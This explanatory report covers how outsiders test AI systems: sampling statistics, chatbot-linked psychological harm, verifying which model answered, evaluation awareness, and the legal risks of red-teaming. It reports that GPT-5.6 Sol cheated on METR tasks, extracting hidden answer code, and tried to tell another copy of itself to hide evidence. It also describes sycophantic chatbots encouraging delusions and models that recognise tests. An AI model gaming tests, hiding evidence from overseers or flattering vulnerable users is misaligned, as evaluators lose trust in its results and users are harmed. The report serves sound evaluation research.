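Testers face a related problem when they find no failures at all. Let *p* be the chance that any one trial fails. If trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials in a row succeed is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

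(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. If each of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate received one reply a week, 3,600 of those replies would be dangerous at that rate. A tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out a rate above one in 100,000, or 12 dangerous replies a week.

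For the rule to work, each trial must have the same chance of failing, and one result must not affect or predict another. The prompts must be a random sample of the use the tester wants to describe. The tester must also recognise every failure, because one who misses half of them will far too often record none.

Adversarial prompts break these assumptions. A red teamer looks for requests that are likely to make the model fail, so the failure rate in testing will normally exceed the rate in ordinary use. A test that finds no failures covers only the kinds of attack that the tester thought of, and repeating those attacks doesn't extend the coverage. In the Center's API test, 20 attempts with the same prompt usually gave nearly the same result as one, so 300,000 trials of 60 prompts would provide little more information than trying each prompt once.

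### From a harmful answer to harm

A harmful answer causes an injury only if the user acts on it and would not have come to the same harm otherwise. A teenager may ignore a dangerous diet plan or find an equally bad one through a search engine. A good answer may also fail to help the user. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did much worse when real people supplied the information, partly because they left things out or misread the reply. Grok's sexualised images cause harm more directly, because publishing one without a woman's consent is itself a harm to her.

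Some harms may not show up in any single reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who seem to drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. It adds that people may lose sleep or withdraw from others even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. A test that scores each reply separately could record no failures in such a case.

Donated chat logs let researchers follow conversations over time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Conversations tended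 to continue much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest, though the researchers note that such messages could be a cause or a result of overuse.

These logs can't show how common such harm is, because many participants came from a support group and the team excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The study also had no comparison group of similar people who came to no harm, so a reader can't tell whether sycophancy in 80 per cent of messages is unusual or typical of these chatbots. An AI model did most of the labelling, and its agreement with the researchers on a sample of 560 messages was only moderate, though close to the researchers' agreement with each other.

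Health records have the opposite gap, with information about the illness but little about the conversation. Moore and colleagues cite Olsen and others, who reviewed psychiatrists' case notes and identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors in a single patient's illness, not the primary cause. Such reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions, but according to the literature review *The Parallel Consultation*, they cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

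Surveys that compare heavy and light users cannot by themselves show that chatbots cause harm. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that problematic use correlates with mental health symptoms, but this correlation could arise because loneliness or depression leads people to use chatbots heavily.

With users' consent, researchers could link chat logs to hospital records and compare chatbot users with people of similar age, diagnosis and history who don't use one. Suppose that 40 in 10,000 of the users and 30 in 10,000 of the others went to hospital for self-harm in a year. The chatbot might account for the extra ten, or the users might have been more unwell to begin with. Records from before they started using it would help show which. A developer could get a clearer answer about a new safeguard by giving it first to a randomly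 chosen half of its users and comparing what happened to the two groups, but outsiders can't run that experiment without the company.

### When one failure is enough

One confirmed counterexample can refute a claim that doesn't depend on a rate, such as a company's promise that its product never does something. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the Center's researchers registered as 13-year-olds without being asked for evidence of it. This showed that the sign-up process failed to enforce the rule, and the researchers didn't need a sample of real teenagers to show it.

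One success may also be enough when an attacker could repeat it. A prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard on biological weapons matters even if ordinary users would never think of it, because attackers would look for it and could share it. Others still have to confirm the success, as with any claim about capability.

A harm can be severe enough to justify action before anyone has a reliable estimate of how often it occurs. The 101 images in the Center's sample that appeared to show children were reason enough to restrict Grok's image tool, whether the total number of such images was closer to 19,000 or 28,000. But to find out whether the restriction worked, someone would have to draw another random sample afterwards and count again, including images Grok makes in private.

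## Whether the system tested is the system people use

A second count of Grok's images would be informative only if the person counting knew what else had changed since the first. Outsiders seldom know this about an AI product. The developer may have replaced the model, or the product may include software that the tester didn't test. An intermediary company may have substituted a cheaper model, or the model may behave differently because it detects a test.

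### Models change and disappear

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of ChatGPT's models and reported large changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites their work as evidence of behavioural drift. One test asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, and the June version did far worse. Critics pointed out that all the numbers were prime, so a model that had switched its habitual answer from yes to no would go from nearly all right answers to nearly all wrong ones without losing any ability. They accepted that the answers had changed, which mattered to anyone whose software relied on the old ones, but the data did not support the popular conclusion that ChatGPT had become less capable.

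That comparison was possible because OpenAI still offered both versions. Outsiders cannot repeat a test while the developer has withdrawn the model. In June 2026, several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with added safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused some test prompts and passed others to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On a test called ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 per cent, so a score published as Fable 5's would have measured Opus 4.8. Anthropic then withdrew its latest models, and outsiders could not retry the blocked prompts while the models were unavailable.

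Tests change too. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of software tasks from 170 to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and updating another 53. Scores from before and after the change are comparable only if METR reruns the older models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of the coding test SWE-bench Verified, criticizes comparisons of scores that companies produced under different conditions. Anthropic, for example, has changed its method in nearly every release since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it scored on 489 of that test's 500 tasks. The critic wrote for a competitor of Anthropic, and 11 missing tasks can shift a score by only about two percentage points, though companies often advertise leads of about that size.

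### The product around the model

A person who uses a chatbot gets the model with the developer's standing instructions, filters, memories of earlier conversations and tools such as web search. A tester who uses the API gets the model, perhaps with some of the filters, and supplies the instructions and tools. Either version could be safer.

ChatGPT can respond very differently in a user's account than through the API. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, at least nine of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer in the teenage accounts but never through the API. The cause might be the earlier messages in the conversation, the product's instructions or something else the Center could not see.

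Some of the added software is hard to detect even for a tester who looks for it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes one example, which Anthropic disclosed in the system card, or technical report, for Fable. If a classifier detected someone using the model to develop frontier language models, which the terms of service prohibited, the classifier would silently degrade the model's behaviour. An evaluator testing how well Fable could do AI research, an ability that developers treat as a potential danger, might have recorded poor answers and concluded that the model was weak. The system card warned readers about the practice in general, but because the measure was silent, a tester could not tell which answers it had affected.

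With AI agents, the tester also has to choose a harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. METR reported how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated when run in METR's own harness, although OpenAI had also supplied a guide to setting up the harness of its coding product, Codex. Using the same harness for every model makes their results comparable, but Codex is closer to what customers use. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted by NPR, warns that each step from a model to a system to several agents working together adds variance to the results. A tester could measure part of that variance by running the same sample of prompts through both the API and the product.

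### Which model answered

Many companies sell access to models they did not develop. These companies can save money by secretly using a smaller model, or a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely and so needs less memory. Cai and colleagues tried to detect such substitutions by simulating them with open models, whose originals they could run for comparison. They did not accuse any company of cheating.

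Asking models to identify themselves was unreliable. They usually gave only a family name and a developer, and a hidden instruction to claim to be Meta's Llama often defeated the method. Software trained to recognise a model's style can tell different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy was close to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when it had to tell a model from its quantised copy. Quantisation also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its quantised copy scored 77.8. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

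A statistical method called model equality testing does better in some cases. The tester collects many replies from the suspect service and from a trusted copy of the model, then calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²):

MMD² = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The test measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If the same model produced both sets of replies, the measured difference between the sets should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger difference could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones.

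A provider can defeat this test by substituting only some of its replies. If it substitutes a share *s* of them, the true MMD² falls to *s*² times its full value. With 20 per cent substituted, MMD² falls to 4 per cent of its full value, and in the experiment the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

Log-probabilities provide a stronger signal, but the provider can stop supplying them. The tester also needs a reference copy of the model, which rules out closed models. A mismatch also doesn't prove fraud. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to two small models set to always choose the most likely token. The replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machines, probably because the hardware and software differed. The researchers concluded that no software method works reliably against a determined provider. They saw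 more promise in secure hardware that attests to which code and weights are running. The secure hardware reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3 per cent under heavy load, but providers would have to adopt it and users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines relay services, which pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. It builds reference fingerprints for 16 models from 10 families, including Claude and GPT, and tries to estimate what share of replies a relay has substituted. This approach could expose a dishonest relay, but it would help less if the developer itself changed the model, because the endpoint that provides the reference would change too.

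### What a cryptographic proof would establish

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that lets a provider prove which model produced a reply. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists independent evaluators among the intended users, because they could confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. The process has four steps:

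1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, so that the same input always gives exactly the same result.
2. It publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the model's weights that does not reveal them.
3. It answers a request and computes a proof that the committed model produced the reply.
4. The user, or anyone else who has the commitment, the prompt and the reply, runs a program that accepts or rejects the proof.

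The checker can verify the model's work without repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The checker can pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying *A* by *B*. If all the arithmetic is done modulo a prime number *q* and *C* is wrong, the two results will match by chance at most one time in *q*. FlashProve's protocol is much more elaborate, but it also relies on random checks that a false claim is extremely unlikely to pass.

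Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

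An evaluator could record the commitment of the model it tested, and a user could check later replies against it. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on verification, likewise argues that an auditor could learn whether the running model is the one third parties evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) also proposed attaching proofs to benchmark results, so that readers would not have to take a developer's score on trust.

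A valid proof identifies the model but is not evidence that the model is safe, since a provider could attach one to every dangerous answer. The user also needs to get the commitment from someone other than the provider. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that a user who accepts it from the service under suspicion has no independent basis for identifying the model.

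The proof may also cover only part of a reply. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that FlashProve checks a single token by default, and that its option to check every token uses a looser standard. It does not check random sampling, which chatbots commonly use to choose their words, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as complete. Solberg built a competing system, but Ticong also warns that a proof applies only to the positions selected for checking. Filters, routing and other software around the model would need separate evidence.

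FlashProve also doesn't yet fit how companies run their models. Services normally use floating-point arithmetic, in which small rounding differences can change a word. Of 192 stored replies produced that way, none matched the whole-number model's top-ranked token at every position. To use exact proofs, a provider would have to serve the whole-number version, and testers would have to test that version too.

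Generating a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as an ordinary system needs to process the same text. This is still a large improvement. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best zero-knowledge methods, which hide the weights, were thousands of times slower than normal use. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many conversations contain, and Anthropic has not announced plans to use it for Claude. Solberg's Sable handles 16,384 tokens and proves the whole reply, including the sampling, but it does not hide the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would leak those of a closed model.

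### When a model recognises a test

Even with proof that the weights are identical, a tester cannot assume that the model will behave the same way in use. Researchers often look for evaluation awareness by counting the runs in which a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over an experimental training run. Those figures describe one experiment, so they don't give the rate for a product. These counts also miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing about it.

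Newer evidence is less precise. In June 2026, METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but did not report how often either occurred. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Both may be right, since a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, or change it only to get a better score.

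METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had detected incidents during internal use, including the model's attempts to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence, and had reported them to METR. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these incidents, it would probably catch worse tendencies too. But METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection.

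### One set of runs, three results

Scoring can change a result even when the model, the tasks and the transcripts stay the same. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If the chance of success on a task of *t* hours is

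1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* ln *t*))

then it equals one half when *a* = *b* ln *t*, so the horizon is e^(*a*/*b*) hours.

METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

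| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent (two of five) if the tester discards the cheating attempts, and 70 per cent if they count as successes. Only the last rate puts the task within the model's 50 per cent horizon. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the cheating attempts also left no data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

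Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants a working program, but it may understate the limit of a model's abilities, because the model might have completed the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success mixes skill at the task with skill at breaking the test. The choice also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

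METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly more capable than its leading rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI. Its assessment of GPT-5 also relied partly on evidence from OpenAI.

### What a repeatable report contains

A test report should give the exact version of the model, since a name such as "ChatGPT" covers many, and the dates of the first and last runs, since the developer may have updated the product in between. It should also state whether the tester used the API or the product, which tools, filters and memories were active, and what the settings were, including temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Cai and colleagues warn that if a provider keeps the temperature secret, a tester can't tell whether a low score comes from a high temperature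 or a substituted model.

A test report has to quote the prompts word for word, including any instructions from the harness, because METR believes that small differences in wording can affect how often a model cheats. The scoring rules should cover awkward cases such as refusals, cheating, answers from a fallback model and conditional advice. Readers who have the raw outputs can apply a different rule and see whether the conclusion still holds. METR publishes analysis code and raw data for its time-horizon work, so readers can do this kind of check.

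Evaluators can usually publish the version, dates and most settings safely. It is unsafe to publish prompts that reliably defeat a safeguard against biological misuse, or outputs that contain a working attack on software still in use. Transcripts may include personal information. Scoring rules are usually harmless, but a detailed answer key can spoil a test because developers may train on it or a model with web access may find it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect.

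A tester who withholds such material can still publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that is computed from the files and changes if they do. A vetted checker who later receives the files can recompute the hash to confirm that they have not changed since the report came out.

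## Legal risks and account bans for uninvited testers

Invited evaluators have permission, but someone who tests a public chatbot without asking can lose their account and, in some circumstances, face a lawsuit or a criminal charge. A report with enough detail for others to repeat the test also shows the developer which of its rules the tester broke.

Suppose a university researcher suspects that a chatbot gives worse housing advice to people with certain names, and that it tells teenagers how to hurt themselves. She opens several accounts under invented names, posing as a 13-year-old on one of them, and uses a script to send thousands of prompts. When the chatbot refuses, she tries jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Then she publishes her results. Federal law restricts her less than it seemed to a few years ago, but the company's own rules may forbid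 most of what she did.

### Terms of service and account bans

To open an account, a researcher must accept the terms of service, a contract that usually includes a policy on forbidden uses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that the terms of the most popular systems prohibited much of what safety researchers do, including jailbreaking. The companies meant these rules to deter misuse, and several claimed to support independent research, but they did not clearly state when they would allow it.

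A company can close an account without going to court or proving that the user caused any harm. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether the companies had good reason. In the one public case, the artist Reid Southen, one of Longpre's co-authors, tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work, and the company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave suspended users no refund, and the losses soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account.

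Tim Boucher, an online-safety researcher, wrote in a statement for the Copyright Office that a service had banned him for red teaming it. This is also a first-hand account that gives only one side.

The review covered each company's arrangements for enforcing its rules:

| Company | Gave users some justification for enforcement | Had an appeals process | Suspensions of researchers known to the reviewers |
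|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes |
| Inflection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

The last column records what a group of researchers happened to know, and it reflects which companies' models they tested as well as how strict each company was. Most of this kind of testing used OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama. Researchers can run Llama on their own computers, so Meta has no account to suspend.

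The threat of a ban can change research even if the company never bans anyone. Researchers need the same accounts for other projects, so some choose safer subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images, or share a serious finding only with close colleagues. Longpre and colleagues gathered these observations from informal conversations among themselves and people they knew. They acknowledge that this method leaves out anyone who had already decided against safety research, which makes it impossible to estimate how much work the rules prevent.

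### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access, and it allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. Two court decisions make it hard to argue that breaking a website's terms makes a visit unauthorised. If it did, the researcher's use of invented names could be a federal crime.

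In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), computer scientists wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test whether the sites' software discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms prohibited false information, so the researchers asked a federal court in Washington to rule that prosecuting them would violate the First Amendment. The judge decided that breaking a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the part of the CFAA at issue. Since the planned research was not a crime under that provision, he dismissed the case without deciding the constitutional question. The decision closely fits the researcher's housing test, but other courts don't have to follow it.

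The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) binds lower courts. A police sergeant in Georgia had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money, which his department's rules forbade. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a person exceeds authorised access by entering a part of the computer that is off limits to them, such as a closed file or folder, but not by using an open part for a bad reason. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether a contract can close one too.

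Under this test, the researcher is fairly safe while her accounts are active, since the company lets any customer send prompts. Her jailbreaks are harder to classify. A prompt that gets a model to write text it would normally refuse does not obviously access off-limits files, but one that extracts another customer's conversations probably does. Her risk also rises if the company bans her and tells her to stay away, and she returns under a new name. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook explicitly withdrew permission and tried to block it. The decision predates *Van Buren*, but a developer's lawyers would certainly cite it.

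In most civil cases under the CFAA, a company also has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. *Van Buren* links this loss to technical harm, such as damaged files, so embarrassment over the results would not count. Accusations of hacking can still be useful to a developer. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims and alleged that the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

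### Why the 2022 policy suits security research

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. Under the policy, certain terms-of-service violations, such as creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites, are also not enough on their own to justify federal charges. The policy does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own computer-crime law, and the department can withdraw it.

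The policy defines the protected activity as "testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". The tester must also try to avoid harm and use the information mainly to promote security or safety. If a researcher discovers that a hidden instruction on a web page makes a chatbot email a user's files to a stranger, that is a security flaw in the ordinary sense.

Biased housing advice is different because the software is doing what it normally does, and nobody has broken in or obtained anyone's data. Dangerous advice to a teenager is closer to the policy's wording because the researcher can argue that she is promoting users' safety. She would still have to persuade a prosecutor that bad advice is a "security flaw or vulnerability". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists discrimination, inaccuracy,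 toxicity and synthetic intimate imagery among the subjects that existing protections may not cover.

The gap is smaller in practice than it appears from this list. A bias researcher who does nothing worse than use false names can cite the separate guidance on terms of service and *Van Buren*. The definition matters more for someone who goes further, for example by getting past a login to examine a system that a landlord uses to select tenants. A security researcher who did this could cite the policy, but a bias researcher might not be able to.

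By late 2024, the Justice Department had announced that it was exploring CFAA protections for people who disclose AI flaws, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. In early 2026, CyberScoop quoted a warning that the department's 2022 policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research, and reported that the department had given no further guidance.

Some tests carry legal risks unrelated to hacking. A researcher who asks an image generator for sexual pictures of children may commit a crime if it produces them, and the developer's permission would not protect her. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide clear guidance or legal protection for responsible testing of this kind. Without it, an outsider can safely count such images only after other people have made them, and still has to handle them with great care.

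### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress passed it in 1998 with films and music in mind, but it can also apply to software research because computer programs are copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research.

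In 2023, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. Other supporters, including academics and an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council, wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" more broadly, including sexual imagery and copyright infringement. They described three barriers to research: companies could revoke accounts, limit the number of prompts, and use safeguards to block certain inputs. Some researchers had abandoned projects for fear of losing their accounts or being sued.

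Opponents doubted that these barriers were related to section 1201. The groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs also worried that a broad exemption would cover disc players with AI features. At a hearing, a lawyer for one coalition of copyright owners pointed out that the Office could not protect anyone from liability for breaking a contract.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) accepts that AI trustworthiness research has significant benefits and that the proposed uses probably wouldn't infringe copyright. But the Register concluded that the exemption's supporters had not shown that section 1201 was causing their difficulties. They were using programs that ran on someone else's computers, and the owner could exclude them with or without an exemption. The research described was also unlikely to involve the kind of circumvention the section prohibits.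 The Register recommended denying the petition, and the Librarian of Congress accepted her advice in October 2024.

For the researcher in the example, the reasoning is more useful than the result. On the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's reading, the Register's analysis means that none of three common techniques violates section 1201 by itself:

- using jailbreaks or prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads);
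- opening a new account after a ban;
- getting round limits on how quickly a user can send prompts.

Breaking encryption or copy protection for research unrelated to security probably still does. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the article, had represented the Hacking Policy Council in the proceeding and so had a reason to present the outcome as a partial victory. But the Register's conclusion that most such research probably falls outside the section supports his reading.

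The Register of Copyrights' interpretation of section 1201 of the DMCA does not fully protect testers, because a judge could interpret the statute differently. NTIA, which advises the Register, partly disagreed with that interpretation. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), NTIA believed that section 1201 would not apply to most of the proposed research but that certain prompts might violate it. NTIA supported an exemption partly for that reason. Opening a second account after a ban may be lawful under the DMCA but still risky under the CFAA.

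The Librarian called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies" and urged Congress to consider the question. The next round of exemptions has begun, on a timetable set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Petitions were due in August 2026, and in October the Office grouped those for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December, opponents' comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption for which she received a petition, except one for repairing medical devices. Blaze and Bellovin (2026) requested renewal of the security research exemption in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, so it should continue until October 2030. Renewal doesn't change its scope,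 so bias researchers will still be unsure whether it covers them.

### After publication

Two disputes over research on social media suggest what a company might do once the researcher publishes.

In 2020, researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw on Facebook. The company, now called Meta, demanded that they stop, saying the tool's automated data collection broke its terms. In August 2021, it disabled the accounts of the project's leaders, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, which cut off their access to Facebook's advertising data for other research.

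Facebook said it was protecting people who had not agreed to the data collection, and that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to act. The researchers answered that these people were advertisers, and Mozilla defended the extension after reviewing its code. An FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook never had to defend the ban in court because it had not sued anyone.

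X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the Center, whose tests of ChatGPT and Grok appear earlier, reported that hate speech was spreading on the platform. X alleged that the Center had broken its terms by scraping posts (copying them with software) and had violated the CFAA by using another organisation's login to a commercial database of posts. It sought damages for lost advertising, which it put at tens of millions of dollars.

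A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. X wanted compensation for what readers did after seeing the reports, but it had not claimed that the reports were false, as a defamation suit would have required. The judge found that X was trying to punish the Center for its criticism and perhaps discourage other critics. He relied partly on a California law that lets courts dismiss weak lawsuits against public speech early. X appealed.

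The decision would help a researcher whose findings drove away a developer's customers. It would help less if her script had slowed the service or run up a large bill, because the company could then claim a technical loss. A researcher sued in a state without a similar law might have to pay for a much longer case before winning. Developers can also cut off chatbot testers, as Facebook did to a research team without losing anything in court. Chatbots give developers even more control because most of the conversations are private.

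### Visa restrictions

Researchers who are not US citizens have also worried about being barred from the country. In May 2025, the State Department said it would restrict visas for foreigners it considered responsible for censoring Americans. In December it barred five Europeans, including Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of pressuring American platforms to suppress opinions they disliked, and said he was ready to bar more people.

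Ahmed was living in the United States as a permanent resident, so he faced deportation. He sued, and within days a judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which represents academics, journalists and campaign groups, challenged the wider policy. *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* (Tagliasacchi and Snyder, 2026) reports that Chief Judge James Boasberg in Washington suspended the policy in July 2026 because it probably violated the First Amendment. It penalised people who wanted platforms to moderate more content but not those who wanted less, which made it viewpoint discrimination. The court also accepted that the policy had harmed the Coalition, because some foreign researchers had stopped or narrowed their work and others had become afraid to discuss it in public.

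Tagliasacchi and Snyder had been legal externs at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, and they oppose the policy. The ruling is also preliminary, since the judge decided only that the challenge would probably succeed.

The policy concerned social media, so it seems unlikely to have covered a foreign scientist who tests whether a model can help with biology. The risk is clearer for someone who counts sexualised Grok images on X and then calls on the company to remove them, because that person is both studying an AI system and arguing for moderation.

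### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. One is a legal safe harbour, under which the company would agree not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its published rules. It would treat their testing as authorised under the CFAA, make no claims under the DMCA and waive any terms that prohibit the work. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make known that she had acted in good faith.

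A legal safe harbour would not stop a company from closing a tester's account. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" therefore also proposes a technical safe harbour, in which the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, offers a transparent appeal and restores access it removed by mistake. The company also promises not to restrict research merely because the results might be against its interests.

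The researcher, in turn, would have to test only the systems covered by the policy, avoid other people's data and report flaws promptly. She would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so that the company could fix the flaw first.

An open letter published with the paper in March 2024 asked AI companies to adopt both promises, and more than 100 researchers and other experts had signed it when it appeared. OpenAI had already added academic research on model safety to its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the paper, though the scope remained ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours, but each reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, and their policies mostly covered traditional security problems such as account break-ins. In February 2025, Stanford HAI found that no major developer offered comprehensive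 protection for third-party evaluation.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wanted the federal government to press companies to do more. They noted that Congress already encouraged bug bounties and legal protection for security research, but not for AI safety research.

The security industry has since produced standard wording. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes where organisations pay people to report flaws, published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's documentation page *Safe Harbor* presents the AI statement separately from the one for traditional security research. A company that adopts the AI statement promises not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers against claims by others. It can also display a banner on its HackerOne profile.

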